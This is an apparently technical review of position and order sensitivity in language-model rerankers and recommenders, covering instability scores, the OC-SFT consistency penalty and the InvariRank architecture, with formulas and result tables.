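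The models may be the cause. If a small model's first choice is only slightly more likely to be right than a random pick, ten first choices contain little information, and the final probabilities mostly reflect chance. Ma and colleagues warned that smaller models tended to repeat the input order or produce invalid output on this task. The InvariRank paper offers a different explanation: STELLA is designed to improve recommendations under position bias, not to produce consistent preferences.

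STELLA had the best HR@5 even though its top five was nearly random, possibly because the other methods were not far above chance either. A random ranking of 25 candidates has an HR@5 of 0.20 if one is relevant, 0.37 if two are, 0.50 if three are and 0.62 if four are. Every Amazon Books list contained at least one relevant book, so chance was at least 0.20, yet STELLA scored only 0.23 to 0.26 and the other methods 0.21 to 0.25. On MovieLens, the comparison with chance depends on how many relevant films the lists contained, and the results do not include a random baseline. STELLA's lead of 0.036 over zero-shot ranking is therefore weak evidence of better recommendations, especially since its nDCG@5 was only 0.002 higher. A developer who monitored only HR@5 and exposure would still have preferred STELLA to the plain model, without noticing that a new input order changed STELLA's rankings almost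 completely.

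## Whether two orderings predict the next four

Order averaging runs the ranker several times per query, so a developer may want to use it selectively. The system could rank each list in two orders and try more only when the two rankings disagree. This works only if the queries whose first two rankings disagree are also the ones whose rankings vary under new orders.

*When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?* (Du, 2026) tested that assumption. It is a preprint by a single independent researcher. It covers two 7-billion-parameter language models and two recommendation datasets, so its numbers may not hold for other rankers. In its favour, Du fixed the orders, comparisons and statistical tests before generating the new rankings, and part of the argument is algebra that readers can check.

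### Eight orders of twenty candidates

Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B ranked lists of 20 candidates for 1,113 queries from MovieLens-1M, a film dataset, and 339 from KuaiRec, a short-video dataset. Each candidate kept its letter when it moved, and the models generated their rankings without random sampling, so differences between rankings came from position.

Each list went through the same eight orders, a default and seven fixed shuffles. The default order and one shuffle formed the probe, the two orders that a developer would run first. Du computed one instability score from the probe and another from each target of four orders, then correlated the two scores across queries. The targets shared zero, one or two orders with the probe.

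The instability score measures how much each candidate's exposure varies. A candidate at rank r in the top ten receives 1/log₂(1 + r), divided by the total for all ten places, and a candidate below tenth place receives nothing. First place is worth 0.220, second 0.139 and tenth 0.064. If x⁽ˢ⁾ lists the exposures of all 20 candidates under order s, and x̄ is the average of these lists over m orders, the score is

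Vₘ = (1/m) Σₛ ‖x⁽ˢ⁾ − x̄‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If two rankings differ only by a swap of first and second place, V₂ is 0.0033. A swap of ninth and tenth gives a value about 950 times smaller, although Kendall's tau would count the two swaps equally. A swap of tenth and eleventh gives 0.0020, because one candidate loses all its exposure.

### When the target contains the probe

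Call the probe pair A and the other two orders in a target B, with average exposures μ_A and μ_B. The average over all four orders lies halfway between μ_A and μ_B. Each exposure list in A therefore differs from it by its own deviation from μ_A plus (μ_A − μ_B)/2. The two deviations within a pair cancel when added, so squaring and summing leaves no cross terms:

- Pair A contributes 2V₂(A) + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²/2.
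- Pair B contributes 2V₂(B) + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²/2.

Adding these and dividing by four gives

V₄ = V₂(A)/2 + V₂(B)/2 + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²/4.

Half of the probe's score is thus part of the target's score. If the probe's two rankings happen to be unusually different, V₂(A) is high, which raises V₄ even if the query is no less stable than others. Statisticians call this part–whole correlation.

The identity alone does not prove that the correlation is positive, because the other two terms can move the opposite way. Suppose a film's exposure in one query is 0.2 under one probe order, 0 under the other, and 0.1 under both remaining orders. The film contributes 0.01 to V₂(A) and 0.005 to V₄. In another query, its exposure is 0.2 under both probe orders and 0 under the other two, so it contributes nothing to V₂(A) but 0.01 to V₄. If all queries were like these two, the correlation would be negative, and the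 probe would pick out the queries that are less sensitive to order.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much correlation reuse usually creates. Assume that all queries are equally unstable, so there are no real differences for the probe to detect, and that exposures under different orders are independent normal draws around each query's average. The three terms of the identity are then independent and equally variable, so the correlation between V₂(A) and V₄ is 1/√3, or about 0.58. Du averaged V₄ over the six possible targets that contain both probe orders. In the model, this raises the correlation to about 0.69, because some of the chance variation in the other orders averages out.

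### Results with and without shared orders

The table gives the correlations between probe and target. In the last column, Du enlarged the probe to four orders and kept the target separate:

| Model and dataset | Two-order probe, both orders reused | Two-order probe, none reused | Four-order probe, none reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MovieLens | 0.703 | 0.104 | 0.144 |
| Qwen, KuaiRec | 0.680 | 0.102 | 0.045 |
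| Mistral, MovieLens | 0.718 | 0.281 | 0.423 |
| Mistral, KuaiRec | 0.600 | −0.061 | near zero |

When the target reuses both orders, the correlations are high but close to the 0.69 that the simple model produces when there is nothing to predict. When the target contained only new orders, the probe had modest predictive value for Mistral on MovieLens and little or none elsewhere.

The pattern held when Kendall's tau replaced the exposure score, with correlations of 0.563 to 0.702 when both orders were reused and −0.113 to 0.237 when none were. Du had built the main lists to include relevant candidates of both high and low popularity, but lists taken unchanged from a retrieval system showed a similar gap.

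Removing the distance between the two probe rankings from V₄ left correlations of 0.167 to 0.509, but this also isn't enough. V₄ combines the distances between all six pairs of rankings, and four of the remaining five distances still involve a probe ranking.

A correlation with new orders may be weak because two rankings are too few to measure a query's instability, or because the queries hardly differ in instability. More probe orders would help only with the first problem. They clearly helped in one of the four cases, Mistral on MovieLens. The gain of 0.040 for Qwen on MovieLens could be due to chance, and there was no improvement on KuaiRec. This suggests that the KuaiRec queries differ little in instability, although four orders may still be too few to measure it.

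Du reports a puzzlingly small overlap between the quarter of queries that looked least stable under the two-order probe and the quarter that looked least stable under the four-order probe. Only 13% to 24% of the queries in the two groups combined were in both. Two quarters chosen at random would give about 14%, and these two should overlap considerably more, because the four-order probe contains the two-order one. The figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

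All the results also depend on one particular probe, which always included the default order. A different pair of shuffles might have predicted better or worse.

### How far averaging moves a ranking, and in which direction

Du next merged the rankings from the four new orders with a Borda count and measured how far the merged ranking's exposures were from the default ranking's. The correlations between the probe's instability and this distance ranged from 0.142 to 0.426, and all four were clearly above zero.

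This result also involves an overlap, because the default ranking is both half of the probe and the starting point of the move. Under the same simple model as before, that overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.4. The result is therefore not evidence that some queries stay unstable under new orders, but it is still useful to a developer because averaging would replace the default ranking.

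Instability did not predict whether the move was an improvement. Du defined improvement as bringing the exposure of popular and less popular items closer to their shares of the relevant candidates. The correlation between instability and improvement ranged from −0.131 to 0.034. On average, merging improved the balance on MovieLens and worsened it on KuaiRec, for both models.

Instability measures the distance between rankings, so it cannot show whether a shift will reduce an error or increase it. If popular films should receive 65% of the exposure and now receive 55%, a shift of ten points could bring them to 65% or to 45%. Instability is the same in both cases, but the first shift removes the error and the second doubles it. Du calculated the correlation between instability and gains only for the balance between popular and less popular items, so the experiment does not show whether instability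 predicts gains in relevance.

### Spending extra passes on unstable queries

Du tested the developer's plan directly by simulating policies that ran four more orders for the least stable 10%, 25% or 50% of queries, making 12 policies across two models and two datasets. The alternatives were averaging every query, averaging none, choosing queries at random, or choosing them by how uncertain the model's probabilities were in a single pass.

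Seven of the 12 policies were strictly dominated, meaning that some alternative used no more passes, did at least as well on both exposure balance and nDCG@10, and was better on at least one of the three. Five of the six policies on KuaiRec were dominated, as were two of the six on MovieLens. The other five were not necessarily good choices, since each may have done better on one measure but worse on another.

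The two-order probe is at a disadvantage because it uses two passes on every query, while a single-pass signal uses one. If a share r of queries receives four more passes, a policy based on the probe averages 2 + 4r passes per query, and one based on a single pass averages 1 + 4r. At an average of three passes, the probe policy can give the extra passes to a quarter of queries, and the single-pass policy can give them to half.

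### Predicting flips from a single pass

Single-pass signals have worked better on tasks with fewer options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, found that answers flipped mostly on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. In the median case, a randomly chosen question that flipped had a smaller gap between those probabilities than a randomly chosen stable one 85% of the time. The margin model of language-model judges would predict this pattern.

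*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) instead applied a linear classifier to a judge's internal activations as it compared two answers in one order, to predict whether swapping them would change the verdict. For all four judges tested, the classifier outperformed a baseline that combined other information from the same pass, including which answer the judge chose. Including the choice is an important control because a judge that strongly favours the first slot will rarely change its verdict after choosing the answer in the second.

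These results don't contradict Du's. A flip is a change in one choice, which depends mostly on one margin. Instability over 20 candidates combines many close and distant pairs, so two long lists may have similar total instability even when the unstable pairs within them are easy to identify.

Another approach is to learn a judge's usual reaction to a swap from many items and apply it to new ones. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, do this for panels of judges. They estimate the margin between two answers from the other judges' responses, then calculate how far the usual reaction would shift the judge's probability of choosing each answer. They leave out the judge's own responses on that item to avoid circularity, for much the same reason that Du keeps the target orders out of the probe. Their final risk score also includes two other signals, so its success in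 finding wrong verdicts does not show how much the swaps contributed.

### Average sensitivity and single queries

A few shuffles per query can measure a ranker's average order sensitivity accurately even if they reveal little about any single query. Suppose that the true average tau varies between queries with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the choice of two particular orders adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 1,000 queries and two orders each, the standard error of the overall average is

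√((0.1² + 0.2²)/1000) ≈ 0.007.

But if the tester measured the same queries again with two new orders each, the two sets of results would correlate at only 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2, so ranking the queries by stability would mostly reflect chance. Using ten separate pairs of orders per query would raise the correlation to 0.71 but require ten times as many ranking runs.

Psychologists call a similar situation the reliability paradox. *Reliability and statistical power* illustrates it with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The mismatch slows people down in almost any small sample, but the size of a person's slowdown on one day often poorly predicts its size on another.

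For a fixed number of passes, adding new queries usually makes the average more precise than reshuffling old ones does. With the same 2,000 passes spent on 100 queries with 20 orders each, the standard error would be at least 0.1/√100 = 0.010, even if 20 orders removed all the random error within each query. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the general rule for language-model tests that repeated runs reduce the noise within each question, but only more questions reduce the uncertainty from sampling the questions.

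Repeated runs matter more when a developer compares two rankers on the same queries, because some queries are hard for both and this shared variation cancels. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that noise from repeated answers was typically larger than the remaining variation between questions in such comparisons, so extra runs per question were worthwhile. Wang measured the accuracy of randomly sampled answers, so a tester would need a pilot run to see whether the same holds for order sensitivity.

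### Sampling queries and orders

To estimate the uncertainty of an average, the tester should resample whole queries, keeping all the rankings of a query together, as Du did 1,000 times. Twenty rankings of one list yield 190 values of tau, but these values are not independent because they share the same candidates and rankings. Miller shows that on one reading test, which had groups of questions about the same text, treating the questions as independent made the standard error a third of its correct size.

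Anyone who claims that a score predicts behaviour under new orders should test it on orders not used to calculate it. This separation is unnecessary when the score predicts something else, such as relevance. *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated rankings of the same passages with human relevance labels. The rankings varied because of random sampling, not reordering. Agreement between them correlated with a version of nDCG@10 at 0.34 to 0.39, so it gave some indication of quality. It was less informative for queries with many relevant passages, where different rankings can be equally good.

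A report should also state how many orders the tester used, because some measures rise with that number. For randomly chosen orders, V₄ is on average 1.5 times V₂, so the same ranker appears less stable with four orders than with two. The share of items found unstable also grows. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a model that chooses among listed options, counted how many of its unstable items would show different answers in a smaller test. Two random orders exposed 56% of the unstable items with five options and 48% of those with twelve, while four orders exposed 92% and 82%. The full test used only six orders for the twelve-option items, so it probably missed some unstable ones, and the true shares for twelve options may be lower.

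## Scorers of equal ranking quality that lead to different decisions

Kendall's tau and Du's instability score both measure how far a ranking moves when a tester shuffles the candidates. Whether that movement matters depends on how a system uses the scores. A legal search system might send every document above a fixed score to a reviewer. A question-answering system might pass the five highest-scoring passages to a language model that writes the answer. A developer might use the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses as a training example for a chatbot. Frohmann and colleagues measured how often shuffling the candidates changed each of these outcomes.

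The experiments used 26 collections of test queries. In 18 of them, the scorer reranks 100 passages from a first-stage search, in five prompts of 20. In another three, it searches ten passages for the two that together support the answer to a question. In the other five, it ranks between four and eight chatbot responses. The main scorer was Qwen3-4B, which gave each candidate the average grade described earlier. It scored every list in ten random orders.

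Every step after the scorer stayed fixed, so any change in the outcome came from the scores. The threshold was a cutoff tuned for each collection on half of its queries and applied to the other half. The overlap between two retained sets is the number of documents in both, divided by the number in at least one. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B wrote the answers. The flip rates for answers and preference pairs are defined as in GPT-5.4's results on tied grades.

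### The average score and the order residual

For a set of candidates x in input order π, Frohmann and colleagues split each candidate's score into two parts:

f(x, π) = μ(x) + δ(x, π).

Here μ is the candidate's average score over all orders, and δ, the order residual, is its score in a given order minus μ. If page B scores 0.9 in half of all orders and 0.7 in the other half, μ is 0.8 and δ is either 0.1 or −0.1. An equivariant scorer has a residual of zero, although its average can still depend on the other candidates scored with it.

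The residual always averages to zero, which makes its cost easy to calculate. If the correct score y is the same for every order, the average squared error is

average of (f − y)² = (μ − y)² + average of δ²,

because the cross term 2(μ − y)δ averages out. If page B's correct score is 0.6, its squared error is 0.09 in half of the orders and 0.01 in the other half, or 0.05 on average. Of this, 0.04 comes from μ being too high and 0.01 from the residual. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021) states the general result: when the target does not depend on order, or on some other symmetry of the input, averaging over that symmetry never increases the expected squared error. But averaging leaves any error in μ untouched, and the guarantee does not extend to nDCG@10, which is not a squared error.

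### The share of pairs that swap

To measure the residual's effect on a ranking, Frohmann and colleagues take the average Kendall's tau between the ten rankings and define

tau-PSI = (1 − mean tau) / 2.

Without ties, this is the share of candidate pairs that swap between two rankings. Suppose that two rankings order C of the P pairs alike and D differently. Then tau is (C − D)/P, and since C + D = P,

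(1 − tau)/2 = (P − C + D)/2P = 2D/2P = D/P.

For ABCD and BACD, which differ on one pair of six, tau-PSI is 1/6, or 0.17. For two unrelated rankings it is about 0.5.

Tau-PSI is named after an older, different measure, the Position Sensitivity Index. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) uses the older index to test whether search quality depends on where in a passage the evidence appears. The index is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest quality at any position to the highest, so it is 0.25 when quality is 0.6 at the best position and 0.45 at the worst. Unlike tau-PSI, it requires relevance labels.

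### Five scorers with nearly the same nDCG@10

Frohmann and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-4B to reproduce grades for passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. The grades came from the untrained model itself, so a stronger teacher cannot explain the results. The versions differed in how their training handled order, as later paragraphs explain. In the table, the first three measures are averages over the reranking collections, the answer flips come from the question-answering collections, and the pair flips come from response ranking:

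| Training method | nDCG@10 | Tau-PSI | Set overlap | Answer flips | Pair flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 0.449 | 0.209 | 0.656 | 0.177 | 0.869 |
| Labels averaged over ten orders | 0.455 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.149 | 0.724 |
| Shuffled inputs | 0.455 | 0.129 | 0.760 | 0.162 | 0.707 |
| DebiasFirst | 0.454 | 0.128 | 0.759 | 0.164 | 0.718 |
| Consistency penalty (OC-SFT) | 0.459 | 0.083 | 0.835 | 0.125 | 0.661 |

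The five scorers are within 0.010 of each other on nDCG@10, but the overlap between the sets each scorer retains under two orders ranges from 0.656 to 0.835. If a threshold keeps 20 documents each time, the two sets share about 16 documents at the low end of that range and about 18 at the high end.

Two documents near the cutoff are enough to produce this effect. Suppose that the cutoff is 0.50 and that three input orders give the jaguar pages these scores:

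| Order | A | B | C | D | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.48 | A, B, C |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.51 | A, B, D |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.47 | A, B |

Pages C and D trade places between the first order and the second. If they have the same relevance grade, nDCG@10 does not change, but the overlap is only 2/4, because two of the four pages are in both sets. The first and third orders produce the same ranking, so even tau-PSI is zero between them, but page C has dropped out of the set. With 100 candidates, nDCG@10 is also unaffected by changes below tenth place, where documents may still pass a threshold.

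Some of these changes involve relevant documents. Of the documents retained under one order but not another, 21.5% were relevant, compared with 43.8% of those retained under both.

Among the five scorers, the least stable has the lowest nDCG@10 and the most stable has the highest, so they don't show that quality and stability are unrelated. They do show that a difference in quality small enough to ignore can accompany a large difference in the documents retained. Other systems provide better evidence that higher quality doesn't always come with greater stability. GPT-5.4 had a higher nDCG@10 than all five, at 0.468, but its retained sets overlapped by only 0.707, partly because its grades vary even without reordering. Among seven systems with similar average quality, the one with the best nDCG@10 differed from the one with the best overlap on 11 of the 18 collections.

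Tau-PSI was a better guide to overlap than nDCG@10. On the median collection, the order of the two systems under tau-PSI differed from their order under overlap for one of the 15 pairs formed by the six systems, compared with four pairs under nDCG@10.

Stability for one use does not guarantee stability for another either. GPT-5.4 had a lower answer flip rate (0.094) than all five trained scorers, but its retained sets were less stable than those of four of them.

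On the reranking collections, shuffling also changes which passages share a prompt. In the untrained model, a passage's position within its prompt and the prompt's number explained less than a fifth of the variation in the passage's score. Changes in the other passages in the prompt probably account for much of the rest. In the data with ten passages per question, all ten fit in one prompt, so shuffling changes only their order. Tau-PSI still fell there, from 0.159 with training on one order to 0.096 with the consistency penalty, so the penalty helps even when the same passages stay together.

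### Changing the prompt without training

Always entering the candidates in first-stage order hides the residual without reducing it. Frohmann and colleagues tested several remedies that leave the model's weights alone:

| Untrained Qwen3-4B | nDCG@10 | Tau-PSI | Set overlap | Answer flips | Pair flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.439 | 0.221 | 0.877 |
| CapCal | 0.372 | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.217 | 0.874 |
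| Regrouped candidates | 0.422 | 0.297 | 0.443 | 0.221 | 0.878 |
| Average of ten orders | 0.465 | 0.180 | 0.707 | 0.157 | 0.636 |

The pair flip rate of 0.877 is fairly close to chance. A scorer that picked the best and worst responses at random would change the pair about 96% of the time on these collections, because eight responses allow 56 different best-worst pairs.

CapCal corrects the model's probabilities for biases that appear regardless of the passages' content. It had little effect, which is unsurprising if most of the variation in a passage's score depends on the other passages shown with it, because a correction that ignores content cannot account for them.

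When a long list is split across prompts, the usual method puts first-stage ranks 1 to 20 in the first prompt, 21 to 40 in the second, and so on. The first prompt then contains mostly good passages and the last mostly poor ones, so the same grade can mean different things in different prompts. Regrouping deals the passages out in turn, so that the first prompt receives ranks 1, 6, 11 and so on, and every prompt gets a similar mix. This raised nDCG@10 by 0.052 but left every measure of stability almost unchanged.

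The stability result follows largely from the test design. The program shuffles all 100 passages before dividing them among the prompts, so the groups are random whether it cuts the list into blocks or deals it out in turn. The two methods should therefore be about equally stable. To find out whether balanced groups make the scores more stable, a tester would have to keep the groups fixed and shuffle only within them.

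### Averaging ten orders

Order averaging improved both quality and stability. Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) had already used it in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* when scoring several passages in one prompt. On a collection of legal searches, averaging 15 runs raised GPT-4o's nDCG@10 from 0.438 to 0.513 when passages shared a prompt, but only from 0.449 to 0.468 when each passage had its own.

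Repeated runs also average out random sampling, so Korikov and colleagues compared shuffled prompts with identical ones. They measured quality by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when relevant passages score above irrelevant ones. With 30 legal passages in one prompt, 15 identical runs of Claude Sonnet 3 raised the area from 23% to 27%, while 15 shuffled runs raised it from 20% to 32%. For GPT-4o, both methods reached 45%, so shuffling added no benefit.

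In the experiment by Frohmann and colleagues, nDCG@10 rose from 0.370 with first-stage order to 0.415 with a single random order, probably because shuffling breaks up the uneven groups. Averaging ten orders added another 0.050, for a total gain of 0.095. In ResRank's results, random order was instead worse on average than first-stage order, so the effect of shuffling depends on how the reranker receives its candidates.

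*Data Augmentation* (2026) shows mathematically why averaging over a few random orders helps without removing the problem. Averaging leaves μ unchanged and shrinks the residual towards zero. With ten independent orders, the residual's variance falls to a tenth, so its typical size falls by a factor of about three (√10). Tau-PSI fell by only two fifths, from 0.298 to 0.180. Averaging probably helps least with the closest pairs, as with the film rankings.

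### Training on several orders

Training can reduce the residual once, which avoids running ten passes on every query. One method averages the teacher's grades over ten orders before the student learns from them. This removes much of the order dependence from the labels, but the student can still become order-dependent itself. Another method trains the student on the same passages in different orders with the same target grades, as RankVicuna's training did. DebiasFirst adds weights that correct for position, but in this experiment they made no measurable difference.

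Training on shuffled inputs already penalises disagreement between orders. Let s₁ and s₂ be a passage's grades in two orders, s̄ their average and y the target. The average squared error is

((s₁ − y)² + (s₂ − y)²)/2 = (s̄ − y)² + (s₁ − s₂)²/4.

For example, with a target of 2 and grades of 1.8 and 1.4, both sides equal 0.20. On the right, 0.16 comes from the average grade being too low and 0.04 from the disagreement. Ordinary training gives the two terms equal weight.

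The consistency penalty allows a developer to give disagreement more weight. Frohmann and colleagues call their method order-consistency supervised fine-tuning (OC-SFT). For N orders of the same passages, its loss is

L = mean (s₁ − y)² + λ × (1/N) Σᵢ mean (sᵢ − s̄)²,

where each mean is over the passages in the prompt. The first term compares the grades from one shuffled order with the targets. The second measures how far each order's grades are from their average. The weight λ sets how much this disagreement counts.

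The reranking experiments used two orders and λ = 5. With two orders, each grade differs from the average by half the gap between the grades, so the second term is again (s₁ − s₂)²/4. The passage with grades of 1.8 and 1.4 then contributes 0.04 for the relevance error and 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 for the disagreement, 0.24 in total. The loss therefore penalizes the disagreement more than the error in the first grade. Using up to eight orders per training step made no clear difference to quality or stability, but required more computation.

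Training on shuffled inputs instead of one order lowered tau-PSI from 0.209 to 0.129, and OC-SFT lowered it to 0.083. For two rankings of 100 passages, these values correspond to about 1,030, 640 and 410 swapped pairs out of 4,950. OC-SFT also raised set overlap from 0.656 to 0.835 and lowered the answer flip rate from 0.177 to 0.125.

Other work has found similar benefits from explicit penalties. *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (2022) penalised disagreement between a model's outputs for altered copies of the same input, and found that this improved generalisation with every basic loss it tested. *reWordBench* penalised reward models, which score chatbot responses for training, when their scores changed after paraphrasing. This also made the models more robust to other changes not seen in training.

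### Why the penalty needs a relevance term

If the loss contained only the disagreement term, the model could reduce it to zero by giving every passage a grade of 1.5 in every order. Frohmann and colleagues note that without the relevance term the model collapses into this kind of scorer, which is consistent but can't distinguish good passages from bad ones. The relevance term prevents this because a constant grade is far from most of the targets.

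A model can also lower the penalty by moving all its grades closer together. If it halves the distance between every grade and 1.5, the disagreement term falls to a quarter of its value, but exactly the same pairs swap. To check for this, Frohmann and colleagues divided the size of the residual by the spread of the scores. This ratio was 0.328 for training on one order and 0.154 for OC-SFT, so OC-SFT made the scores more stable relative to their spread. Exact ties rose from 0.017% to 0.351% of pairs, too few to explain the gain.

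Set overlap can be misleading in a similar way, because a threshold that keeps every document has a perfect overlap of 1. The untrained model's tuned threshold did this on one collection. OC-SFT's advantage remained when the scorers retained sets of the same size. Its sets had an average F1, which balances missed relevant documents against irrelevant ones retained, of 0.407, almost the same as the 0.405 for training on one order.

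A more stable ranking can still lead to worse answers. In a further experiment, a "mean teacher" trained the model to agree with a running average of its own earlier weights. This lowered tau-PSI to 0.119, further than shuffled inputs did, but the reader's rate of exactly correct answers fell by 2.3 percentage points. OC-SFT did not measurably change the reader's accuracy compared with training on one order.

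OC-SFT made the answers more repeatable even on questions where it and the scorer trained on one order selected the same five passages. This is probably because the reader is also a language model, so its answers can depend on the order of the passages.

On the four response-ranking collections that label responses as right or wrong, the untrained model's top choice was right in some candidate orders and wrong in others for 65.4% of prompts. OC-SFT reduced this share to 45.3% and raised single-order accuracy from 68.0% to 71.9%. Averaging the untrained model over ten orders gave 73.7% accuracy.

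### Remaining instability and the choice of scorer

OC-SFT reduces the residual but is not guaranteed to eliminate it, and even a small residual can move a document across the cutoff. Averaging the trained model over ten orders raised set overlap further, to 0.950. A single OC-SFT pass beat ten averaged passes of the untrained model on set overlap and answer flips, but not on pair flips. That advantage does not hold against other trained models, since the version trained on one order reached an overlap of 0.869 when averaged over ten.

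OC-SFT was more stable than training on averaged labels for all 12 base models tested, which came from three model families. With labels for 1,000 queries, it was more stable on nearly every collection than the averaged-label method was with labels for 30,000. The λ selected for reranking, 5, was the highest tested, so the experiment does not show whether a larger penalty would work better.

Average quality can hide losses on individual collections. On ArguAna, where the task is to find counterarguments, Qwen3-14B had an nDCG@10 of 0.455 when trained on one order but 0.358 with OC-SFT. For Qwen3-4B, OC-SFT increased the score from 0.257 to 0.311, so the effect depends on the model as well as the task.

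Two of the 18 reranking collections are proprietary legal searches that outsiders cannot check. The main result holds without them, since tau-PSI still fell from 0.20 to 0.09 on the 16 public collections. Two other limits matter more. Frohmann and colleagues kept the threshold and reader fixed, although in practice a developer might adjust them to each scorer. They also did not train a chatbot on the unstable preference pairs, so the effect on the finished model is unknown.

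For passage relevance, a pointwise scorer avoids the problem altogether. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to grade one passage per prompt had an nDCG@10 of 0.466, compared with 0.459 for OC-SFT, a difference that could be due to chance. Shared prompts were still useful for preparing its labels, as pointwise students ranked better by 0.029 when the teacher had graded passages together. In use, however, the pointwise scorer has higher latency than one that grades passages in a shared prompt.

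The choice is different when candidates provide information about each other. On multi-document questions, the same OC-SFT model's nDCG@10 was 0.043 higher with ten passages in the prompt than with one. Replacing the other passages with unrelated ones of the same length removed the gain, so the gain came from their content. No single design was best for ranking responses. Scoring four responses together instead of one at a time raised nDCG@1, which considers only the top choice, by 0.096 on a set of mathematics problems but lowered it by 0.040 on RM-Bench, a test with deliberately misleading responses.

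## InvariRank: a reranker built to ignore candidate order

InvariRank, a recommendation reranker that Bito and colleagues published in April 2026, removes candidate order from the computation. The consistency penalty of Frohmann and colleagues makes a model less sensitive to that order, but the model still receives it and can use it. InvariRank starts from an ordinary decoder-only language model and changes which tokens can attend to each other and how the model numbers their positions.

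### How moving a candidate changes its score

Candidate order can affect a decoder-only model's scores through causal attention and positional encoding. Causal attention lets each candidate draw only on the candidates before it, so moving a candidate changes which others can affect its score. The move can also change the scores of candidates that stay in place. If the films in slots 5 and 20 trade places, the film in slot 10 can now be affected by the film that moved to slot 5, but no longer by the one that moved to slot 20.

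Positional encoding is the second channel. The rotary version treats each token's vector as a set of two-dimensional arrows and turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. How strongly one token attends to another depends on the dot product of their arrows. For two arrows of lengths a and b, with an angle φ between them before the rotation, tokens at positions p and t have the dot product

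a × b × cos(φ + (p − t)θ),

where θ is the angle per position. Only the distance p − t enters the formula, and for a candidate and the user's history it depends on the slot. Titles of unequal length add a smaller effect. Swapping a long title in slot 1 with a short one in slot 20 shifts every film between them, although those films keep their slots.

### Isolated candidates and shared positions

InvariRank closes both channels and scores a list in four steps:

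1. The prompt gives the instruction and the user's history first, then the candidates, with markers around each one.
2. An attention mask lets each candidate's tokens attend to the instruction, the history and earlier tokens of the same candidate, but to no other candidate.
3. The position numbers restart for every candidate. If the instruction and history take up positions 1 to 200, every candidate begins at 201.
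4. The model's average log-probability for a candidate's tokens becomes its score, and the program sorts the candidates by score.

Suppose film A has five tokens and film B has eight. With ordinary numbering, B occupies positions 206 to 213 when it follows A and 201 to 208 when it comes first. In InvariRank, A always occupies positions 201 to 205 and B always occupies 201 to 208. The positions overlap, but this causes no confusion because neither film's tokens can attend to the other's.

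Together, the two changes reduce the score from f(H, cᵢ, c₁…cᵢ₋₁, pᵢ), the general form for a decoder-only model, to

sᵢ = g(H, cᵢ).

In the first layer, a candidate's tokens attend only to the shared context and to each other, at distances that do not depend on the candidate's slot. The context comes before all the candidates, so its token vectors are the same for every list. The candidate's vectors entering the second layer therefore depend only on H and cᵢ, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

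InvariRank is thus a pointwise scorer in practice, even though it processes all 25 films in one pass. A film would get the same score if it were the only one in the prompt. The shared prompt saves computation but doesn't let the model compare candidates.

### A listwise loss for a pointwise scorer

The candidates do influence each other during training. For each pair in which candidate i is more relevant than candidate j, the loss is

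ℓᵢⱼ = |ΔnDCGᵢⱼ| × log(1 + exp(−σ(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

where σ is a constant that sets the scale. The logarithm is small when the more relevant candidate is well ahead and large when it is behind. With σ = 1, it is 0.13 for a lead of 2 and 2.13 for a deficit of 2.

The first factor is the change in nDCG if the two candidates traded places. In a list with one relevant film, moving that film from third place to first changes nDCG by 0.5, while moving it from tenth to ninth changes it by only 0.012, so a mistake at the top counts about 40 times as much. Training uses the whole list to adjust the model, but the trained function g still takes one candidate at a time as input. The same is true of boosted trees trained with a listwise loss.

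### The two changes tested separately

Bito and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B on lists of 25 candidates from MovieLens-32M and Amazon Books. For comparison, they trained the same models with the same scoring and loss but with ordinary attention and position numbers. They also tested each of InvariRank's changes on its own, using the Llama model on MovieLens. The last column follows from tau and gives the number of film pairs, out of 300, that two input orders rank differently:

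| Version | nDCG@5 | Tau | Pairs that swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.768 | 0.886 | 17 |
| Shared positions alone | 0.247 | 0.539 | 69 |
| Mask alone | 0.730 | 0.919 | 12 |
| Both (InvariRank) | 0.726 | 0.988 | 1.8 |

Sharing positions without adding the mask did much worse than making neither change, probably because position numbers no longer show which words belong to the same film. Each film's tokens can still attend to earlier films, and the third token of every film has the same position number.

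Bito and colleagues conclude that the mask removes most of the order dependence and that shared positions refine the result. This is true if the mask is added to a model that already uses shared positions. If the mask is instead added to an ordinary fine-tuned model, it reduces the number of swapped pairs from 17 to 12. Adding shared positions then reduces the number to about two, so by this count they account for two thirds of the improvement.

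### The cost of isolating candidates

InvariRank was more stable than ordinary fine-tuning in all four combinations of model and dataset, but it ranked less well:

| Model and dataset | nDCG@10: ordinary | nDCG@10: InvariRank | Tau: ordinary | Tau: InvariRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B, MovieLens | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.886 | 0.988 |
| Llama-3B, Books | 0.411 | 0.387 | 0.776 | 0.983 |
| Mistral-7B, MovieLens | 0.870 | 0.852 | 0.877 | 0.994 |
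| Mistral-7B, Books | 0.462 | 0.417 | 0.741 | 0.985 |

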